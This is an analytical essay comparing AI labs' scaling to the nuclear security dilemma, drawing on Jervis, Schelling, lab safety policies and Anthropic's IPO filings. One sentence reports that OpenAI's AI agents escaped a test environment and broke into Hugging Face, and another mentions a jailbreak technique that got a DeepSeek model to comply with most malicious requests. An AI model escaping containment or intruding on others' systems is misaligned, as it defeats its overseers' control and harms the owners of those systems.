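# Does the Nuclear Security Dilemma Explain Why AI Labs Keep Scaling?

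## Arms races, first-strike fear and what "enough" means

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. Scholars use the idea to explain how states that want only to be left alone can end up in an arms race. It may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding to their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, since each feared that the other might disarm it in a sudden attack. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence now describe their own position in similar terms, saying that they cannot slow down while their rivals press on. If they are racing out of fear, as the nuclear account implies, removing that fear should slow the race, but it might not if something else drives them.

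Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, and many people distrust them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an "arms race", mainly because AI has uses across the economy while a warhead has very few. Hatz still defends borrowing the nuclear vocabulary because it helps people describe a strategic situation precisely, including where the two cases differ.

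### The security dilemma

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) traced the problem to groups living side by side with no authority above them, a condition much older than the atomic bomb. Only two powers had the bomb when he wrote. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then have more to worry about, and they prepare for the worst. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, the competition for power continues, even if no one wants conquest.

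But the cycle moves faster at some times than at others, and Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, tried to explain why. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

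Jervis named two conditions that make the security dilemma severe. The first is that attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can respond with a smaller one still, and the two settle at a level both can accept. Without that advantage, the build-ups need not shrink. The second condition is that offensive and defensive measures look alike. When they look different, a state that can protect itself with fixed fortifications shows its neighbours that it does not plan to attack, while one that starts buying heavy mobile guns reveals that it does. If the same weapons serve both purposes, any defensive measure looks like preparation for an attack.

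Where both conditions hold, states that want nothing more than they already have will behave like aggressors. Jervis knew of no case that fitted completely, but Europe before 1914 came close, largely because of what its leaders believed. They expected a short war that whoever moved first would win. In the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. A mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can apparently cause much of the harm that a real advantage would.

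Rosato (2026) disputes this scheme in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers never escape the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, technology could do much less to ease competition. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, question the narrower assumption that each further gain for the attacker makes matters worse. In their model, a strong defence is still best for everyone, but as the advantage shifts towards attack, states' welfare first falls and then partly recovers.

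### The fear of surprise attack

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether the mere possibility of a first strike could push two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. The version in a later printing of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, which gives him a reason to shoot first. The householder can work this out, so he now has a reason to shoot first in self-defense. The burglar can work that out too, and each man's fear of being shot gives the other more reason to shoot.

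In Schelling's model of two rational players, such fears do not gradually feed on each other. Each side gets 1 from peace, *h* from a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack, and −*h* if it is caught by surprise. If the opponent has a fixed probability *P* of attacking for no good reason, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and striking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. When the risk from each side is below that threshold, both wait and the risk of war stays at its initial level. If the risk from either side exceeds it, the other has reason to strike, each can see this, and both attack.

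A lower *h* moves the line, and *h* depends on how much an attacker gains by going first. Schelling concluded from this that a state can be better off without some of its ability to attack by surprise, because an opponent with less to fear is less likely to strike first.

The same fear makes a state want more weapons when the ones it has are easy to destroy. Suppose a state wants 200 bombers left after an attack, enough to make any attacker regret it. If it can protect them all, it needs 200. If only one in ten would survive, it needs 2,000. Schelling used these figures to show how little can be learned from a raw count of bombers. The rival sees 2,000 bombers that could attack its own airfields, so it too must build more to have enough left over. Its larger force then makes the first state's bombers even less likely to survive. Jervis made a similar point about land-based missiles that can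 hit other missiles, arguing that a wish for protection can explain very large numbers of them just as well as a plan to attack can.

### When retaliation is certain

The way out is second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. Only the second is stable, because neither side gains anything by striking first.

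A state can sometimes protect its ability to retaliate just by having more missiles. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the state starts with 200, its rival needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the rival needs over 800, and if it starts with 800, the rival needs over 2,400. Two large arsenals can therefore be more stable than two small ones, and a state that falls a little behind has no reason to panic.

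The other option is to hide the weapons. Missiles on submarines are hard to find and, as Jervis pointed out, unsuited to hunting other submarines, so one side can build more of them without endangering the other side's. The number a state wants then depends on technical matters, how much destruction it thinks will deter an attacker, and how large a safety margin it wants, but not on the size of its rival's force.

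In nuclear strategy, "enough", or sufficiency, is the level of forces beyond which more weapons add little or nothing to a state's security. If a state keeps building because it fears a first strike, it should slow down once retaliation is certain, because another missile no longer makes it safer. Jervis added that a state can cancel out a rival's spending on a first-strike force by spending much less to protect its own forces. When he wrote, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one per cent of its national product.

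The prediction has weak points even in theory. A breakthrough in finding submarines would quickly undo sufficiency, so both sides keep up the research. Jervis also took seriously the objection that other countries may read the number of warheads as a sign of resolve. If both superpowers believe that superiority matters in a crisis, then it does matter, because the side that thinks it is stronger will stand firmer. He replied that Washington could weaken this belief by refusing to share it. He thus conceded that a state may keep building well after it is safe.

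### Three things a lab might want enough of

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They have improved their models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money in training. More capable models can also do more harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Several labs have therefore published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a lab will test for and the safeguards it should have in place before it goes further.

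"Safe enough" in such a framework differs from "enough" in nuclear strategy, because being safe can mean different things for a lab. A lab's safety margin is the gap between the risk it judges its models to pose and the most risk it is willing to accept. This margin concerns the lab's own products and tolerance, so even a lab with no rivals could have one. Security against rivals is the lab's ability to withstand what competitors might do to it, such as stealing its models, hiring away its researchers or taking so many of its customers that it cannot pay for the next training run. The competitive lead is how far its best models are ahead of its rivals' best, usually measured in months.

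Second-strike capability gives a state security against rivals. The closest nuclear analogy to a lab's safety margin is protection against a warhead going off by accident. A state could have perfectly accident-proof warheads and still lose all of them in a first strike.

A lead is also not the same as security, since a state can be behind and still be secure. As Jervis recounts it, the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was about whether security depended on a lead. Opponents thought the country was strong enough to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe almost certain. According to a George Washington University summary (2012) of the political scientist Charles Glaser's work, capable nuclear forces can let a weaker state defend itself against a stronger one.

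A hypothetical lab could have a wide safety margin and still be losing to its competitors. Its best model is a year behind theirs. In tests, the model gives no useful help to a would-be weapon-maker and reliably does what its operators ask, so the risk is far below the most the lab would accept. Its customers, however, are leaving for better models, and a competitor has just hired half of its researchers. More safety work might be worth doing, but it would not by itself close the gap or bring the researchers back. If the lab is scaling out of fear, its safety margin does not reduce that fear.

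### Telling fear from gain

Two simple games distinguish the motives for competing. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and competes only because it fears the other won't be. In Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis used as an example, the hunters will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but a hunter who expects another to chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition. Reassurance can preserve cooperation in the stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a reassured player learns only that the other side can be exploited.

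International relations theorists similarly distinguish between kinds of state. Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, builds on the distinction between security-seeking and greedy states. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that the distinction matters for policy because the standard response to a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure state may see the same show of strength as a threat. Andrew Kydd modelled states that cannot tell which kind they face, and defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. According to a review of Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), most analysts usually make the more pessimistic assumption that states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

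One test of a lab's motive is whether it would stop scaling if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. A security-seeking lab would stop, because it scales only to protect itself. A gain-seeking lab, the counterpart of the greedy state, would carry on because of what it stands to win. A lab may have both motives, and then the useful question is how much it would slow down.

Scaling during a race doesn't show whether a lab is frightened or seeking gain, since both kinds of lab would do it. Jervis made a similar point about states that can be secure only by expanding. They might gladly give up expansion in return for guarantees, but without guarantees they act no differently from states that expand for gain. A lab's response to a pause by its rivals is also ambiguous evidence. A frightened lab might keep going because it doubts that the pause will last, as governments doubt one another's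 promises when leaders can change their minds or lose office. A gain-seeking lab might stop for a while because it expects its rivals to start again if it doesn't, which is how players can come to cooperate in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. A clean test therefore has to assume that the rivals have stopped for good, whatever the lab does next.

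## The view that labs scale because they fear being outpaced

Leaders of frontier labs often say that competition forces their pace. In February 2026, when Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. He saw little sense in a company binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

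On this view, a lab that stops training keeps its existing models, but its rivals soon have better ones. Customers switch to those, taking the money that would have paid for the lab's next training run. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems leave too, and governments and competitors give less weight to the lab's recommendations. The rivals keep training, so the world faces much the same danger as before, with one fewer careful developer at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, concludes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

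Anthropic's chief executive makes the argument about influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, hires people drawn by it, and asks them to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for whichever company is ahead, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that scales to keep its influence therefore gives its rivals a reason to scale faster. This is much like the security dilemma Herz described, except that each party is protecting its place at the frontier.

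### How a promise to pause came to depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. This version made little allowance for rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent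 protections.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the second list by itself. The first list is fairly modest and includes keeping up the existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The second includes security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

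Competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its tests gave ambiguous answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The political climate in Washington had turned against regulation, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for any one company. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that the highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A lab with no competitors would still have struggled with ambiguous tests and with spies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold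 could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". It rewrote the policy because it thought that situation was likely. States in a security dilemma prepare for the worst in the same way, but Anthropic was still acting on a prediction about the downsides of pausing alone.

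### What Appendix A commits Anthropic to

The current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its three promises about rivals are in Appendix A. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed or is expected to, probably because AI is doing the research.

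Anthropic also promises to take precautions when it has a clear lead. If it has such a model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and will delay development and release until it has that argument. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant, and this doesn't require the clear evidence that was needed for the obligation to begin.

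Waiting also uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and regards anything under three months as insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, it can wait for six months. If the safety argument takes a year to prepare, the promise lapses halfway through and Anthropic is free to go ahead without the argument. Nothing in this promise works like nuclear sufficiency, because a lead, unlike a hidden missile submarine, gives protection only while the rival stays behind.

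Anthropic makes a different promise if its rivals are careful. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. This is the part of the policy closest to the stag hunt, but it is fragile because it doesn't apply if even one of these competitors is careless.

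The remaining promise is milder and covers any model. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

The fear account is mostly about a lab that is about level with a careless rival, and none of this covers that situation. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve if it goes ahead largely because its models add little to the danger others are already creating. It must also explain publicly how it compared itself with its competitors.

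Anthropic promises to delay if its rivals are far behind or if they are being careful too. A lab that feared being outpaced would make roughly these promises, since in either case it would be less likely to be overtaken while it waited. A lab that wanted to dominate would find it especially unattractive to promise to delay when it had a clear lead, because that is its best chance to make its advantage permanent.

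But Appendix A covers safeguards rather than speed. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop scaling if its rivals stop. Once it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, it may scale as fast as it likes, even if it is far ahead and its rivals have given up. Fear of being outpaced can explain why a lab won't wait for a wider safety margin while its rivals keep scaling. It doesn't explain why the lab would keep scaling once the margin was wide enough, and under this policy a wide margin removes a reason to wait.

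### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a given area if another developer builds or releases a model that reaches the High or Critical danger level in that area without comparable safeguards. High models make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical models could open up new ones.

OpenAI can lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has done this, judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

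OpenAI's stated reason differs slightly from Kaplan's. If someone else has already released a dangerous model, the world is more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards achieve less. That would be true even if OpenAI stood to lose no customers. But OpenAI evidently had competition in mind too, since it attached the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition would help if other labs copied the clause, because no lab could then respond to a careless rival by being even more careless. They could still all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab, as long as each judged that this added little to the overall risk. The clause drew criticism when it came out, and Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those responding to the new framework.

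OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's 2024 exception than to Appendix A, because the clause and the exception both start from strong safeguards and allow the company to lower them. OpenAI's clause is harder to use because a rival must already have acted, while Anthropic only needed to think that a rival was about to act.

The clause apparently still stands, though perhaps not for long. In August 2026, OpenAI told reporters it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old framework to class the new model Astra as the company's first with Critical hacking ability.

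The evidence for Google DeepMind is a remark by its chief executive. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without some involvement from regulators. The remark expresses the same fear, but it commits Google DeepMind to much less than a written clause would.

### What leaders and staff said in 2026

More people at the labs began to talk this way in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had talked about the "need to pace" AI as models grow more capable, and called this "in everyone's interest". Axios reported his remarks in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, along with a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by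 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. The signers asked the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development, and said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be an assurance game, because players in either game would welcome a rule that bound everyone. The rule would remove players' doubts about one another in an assurance game and stop them from exploiting one another's restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. So a lab that asks the government to slow everyone down hasn't shown which game it is in. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for government measures that "shift incentives" as well as ones that help labs monitor each other and coordinate. This is a small clue that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, since monitoring might be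 enough if mistrust were the only obstacle.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than Altman. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (roughly, getting AI to behave as intended and noticing when it doesn't) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents.

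The worry about cybersecurity is closer to the nuclear case than the worry about customers is. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help its owner repair or exploit it, and outsiders can't easily tell which the owner intends. AI for cybersecurity therefore meets Jervis's condition that defence and attack look alike. If every lab builds stronger models to protect against everyone else's, the threat to each lab grows. Pachocki seems to have seen this danger, since he warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

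The claim that no lab can slow down alone is false if taken literally. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI did this without any promise from its rivals and at what it called "great cost". In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). These cases are still compatible with a weaker version of the fear account, in which a lab can't stop for long without being outpaced.

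Racing can also drive talent away from a lab. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving to avoid contributing to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but thought the company was trying its best. One resignation is little evidence of where most researchers would go if a lab paused. But the usual argument, that researchers would leave a lab that fell behind, omits those who might join or stay because it had slowed down.

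### Fear on behalf of a country

Some labs also say they fear that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument and imagines two futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips and has a commanding lead over China. In the other, Chinese labs have caught up with or overtaken American ones, and the Chinese Communist Party has AI good enough to automate repression.

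The essay gives reasons to think that the careless rival might be a Chinese lab. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of the previous year. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic also argued that a close race would put more pressure on companies on both sides to release models without proper testing, and would make governments reluctant to slow them down. It wanted a US lead of 12 to 24 months, at a time when American models were perhaps several months ahead.

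Which rivals a lab fears affects who else would have to stop before it felt safe stopping. If Anthropic worried only about OpenAI and Google, it could stop once they had stopped for good. But if it also worries about China, an agreement among American companies won't be enough, and may even look dangerous. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used this argument against any pause, saying America couldn't do it "because the Chinese won't pause".

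Beijing also sees a bigger American lead as a bigger threat. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. This use was clearly defensive, but the essay quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the situation to sharpening swords while the other side suddenly got a "Gatling gun". If Chinese labs respond by trying harder to catch up, the Americans will have more reason to worry about them.

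Fear of China isn't obviously a reason to scale, though. A country can also widen its lead by slowing its rivals, and Anthropic mostly recommends this approach, through tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese labs from copying American models. If those measures work, American labs could keep the same lead while scaling more slowly. To justify scaling at full speed, a lab would also have to argue that the controls will fail or that no lead is ever big enough. Anthropic comes close to the second argument when it says that there is no finish line, only a continuing contest for advantage.

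### Whether the fear is an excuse

All of this evidence comes from people with a lot to gain if others believe them. A lab that scales for money or power would much rather say that its competitors leave it no choice. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies have long taken one position in public while paying lobbyists to push the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. This matters because a lab trapped by competition should welcome rules that also bind its competitors. It might still oppose a particular bill, but it would need to explain what it wanted instead. Williams and Freund, who think the collective action problem is real, criticize Anthropic more mildly on this point, saying that it seems to do less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning calls for.

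The usual reply is that a company has more to lose by breaking a written policy than by going back on a remark to a reporter that it would like to slow down. When Anthropic changes its policy, its board has to approve the new text and the company has to publish it with a record of the changes, so outsiders can see when it has broken a promise. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after version 3.0 because they had taken the promise to pause as binding.

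Anthropic accepted that drawback and dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the safeguards to become very hard to meet. A lab might do this out of fear of being stuck behind careless rivals, or out of greed, because pausing would soon cost it real money. The change fits both motives about equally well.

Appendix A is better evidence, because a greedy lab would lose far more than a frightened one by keeping the promise about a clear lead. A policy can distinguish the two kinds of lab only if it demands that kind of sacrifice. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its evidence is clear and its lead significant, and it admits that it will often have to rely on its own judgement. A greedy lab could publish the same appendix and never find that the conditions had been met. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead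 for the sake of its mission, but that is his own account. If Anthropic announced a clear lead under Appendix A and then let rivals close some of the gap while the safety argument was still unfinished, that would be stronger evidence of fear, because it would be much harder to fake.

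## The view that labs scale for what they stand to gain

On this view, labs scale for what they stand to gain, and competition affects how fast they scale more than whether they do. A lab whose rivals all shut down tomorrow would still have good reasons to train a better model. It could sell the model to its rivals' old customers as well as its own. Its researchers would still want the prestige of having built it. And if its leaders believe that AI can cure diseases, they would still want to build it for that purpose.

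### A race for a prize

Economists study this sort of competition as a patent race. For example, several firms look for the same drug, and the first to find it gets a patent while the others get nothing. A winner-take-most market is similar but doesn't depend on a patent. One product gets most of the sales even if it is only slightly better, perhaps because customers see little point in paying for the second best.

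Losing a patent race is expensive, but nobody attacks the loser. A firm that never enters may be no worse off than before, whereas a state that stays out of an arms race may end up at its rival's mercy. If a rival stops building in a security dilemma, the threat goes away, and with it the reason to build, but if a rival drops out of a patent race, the prize is still there and the remaining firm is more likely to win it.

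A small example shows how this affects a lab's speed. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a lab that gets there by going fast, and 80 to one that goes slowly and so gets there later. Going fast costs 40 and going slowly costs 10. If two labs go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. Otherwise the faster one wins. The lab can then expect these profits:

| The lab's choice | Rival goes fast | Rival goes slowly | Rival has quit |
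|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Go slowly | −10 | 30 | 70 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the rival is in the race, a lab does best by going fast, whatever speed the rival chooses. Both labs therefore go fast and expect 10 each, though they could expect 30 each if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both greedy labs would welcome a rule that slowed them both down, but not one that stopped them, because stopping earns nothing.

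If the rival quits, the lab slows down, since 70 is better than 60, but it doesn't stop. So a lab that slowed down after its rivals stopped might still have been racing for gain. The lab slows down only because it loses little by waiting. If the late prize were worth less than 70, the lab would go fast even when alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for something close to what the greedy labs in this example would want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for a coordinated slowdown but adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He expects pacing to give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A frightened lab could want the same thing, though, especially if it also feared China and didn't expect Chinese labs to stop.

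### The size of the prize

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. It submitted a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, on 26 October. A week later it submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with results for the third quarter.

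Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the October filing. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) cites filings that show revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter, or about $33.2 billion in nine months. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, so investors evidently expected further growth.

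OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited results for 2025 came out through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors, puts revenue at $13.07 billion and costs at $34 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it took in. It was still valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for its IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Few investors would fund such losses unless they expected a very large return.

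It is less clear that the winner takes most of this market. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead, largely because it had concentrated on business customers early, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reports that by the autumn Anthropic had struggled through a quarter in which customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Unlike a drug company, which faces less competition for some years once it has a patent, an AI lab apparently has to win its customers again with each new model.

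That could change if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve this, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The first lab to succeed might improve its models faster than its rivals could. It might then gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. Compared with a good year of sales, such a lead would be much more attractive to a lab seeking gain and much more alarming to a lab that fears a rival will get it.

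Competition also reduces what labs earn now. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue growth between the second and third quarters. If its rivals stopped scaling, Anthropic could probably charge more and keep more customers.

The labs also do business with each other, as enemies rarely do. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service, which supplies the computing power Anthropic needs to compete with Google's own models. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* that Google and Amazon together stood to own more than a quarter of Anthropic after the share sale. During the Cold War, neither superpower sold missiles to the other or held shares in the other's missile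 programme. Google makes money when Anthropic scales, even if Anthropic's models take some of Google's customers. This arrangement makes much more sense for a company that wants a share of the profits from AI than for one that sees a rival's progress as a mortal threat, though a cautious company might still want it as insurance in case its own models lose.

### What the prospectus tells investors about competition and delay

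A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that might hurt the company. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledged in its warnings that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than it can develop and put in place matching safety measures. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but wants the rest of its plan for pacing AI to apply across the industry.

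These warnings are weak evidence of motive. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list nearly everything that could go wrong. Even a company confident of winning would warn investors that it might lose.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to the amended filing, a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Outside investors can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. If Anthropic turns down a delay that its leaders think is wise, it will be hard to blame those investors. The leaders may still want the company to make money, both for themselves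 and for what the money can pay for.

### Bills that fall due whatever rivals do

Anthropic also had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of 2 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo describes this as spending over the next two decades. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Mills notes that some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls, while customers can reduce their usage quickly.

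Anthropic has committed to more than $530 billion of payments for computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years, by 虎嗅网's count. Spread evenly, that is $53 billion to $66 billion a year, or 78 to 98 per cent of revenue if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year. Computing and infrastructure took 48 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. The actual payments won't be even, but the company clearly signed these contracts expecting to become much larger. If revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47 per cent a quarter, it would more than double in six months and the payments would look manageable.

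The contracts also make it cheaper to keep going. In the example above, a lab without rivals chose to go slowly because this saved it 30. Now suppose it has already agreed to pay the full 40 for computing power, whatever speed it chooses. Going fast still earns 60, but going slowly now earns only 40 because the lab pays for machines it doesn't need. The lab will therefore go fast even without rivals.

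A wider safety margin doesn't reduce any of these bills. It may help the lab pay them, because a lab that is confident its model won't help someone build a weapon can release it to more customers. The lab would still owe the bills if its rivals halted, but they would be easier to pay, since customers would have no better model to switch to and the lab's existing models would sell for longer.

These contracts don't oblige a lab to use the machines for training. It could use them to run existing models for customers or to do safety research, and perhaps rent some of them out. But safety research seldom brings in money directly, and customers may stop paying for an old model. So the commitments mostly push a lab to sell more AI, which leads to more scaling as long as better models are the best way to increase sales.

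Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. Axios reported in June 2026 that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, even though it can draw on a large advertising business. Suppliers and investors therefore have their own reasons to want the labs to keep scaling, much as missile makers had reasons to want the arms buildup to continue during the Cold War.

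### Cures and abundance

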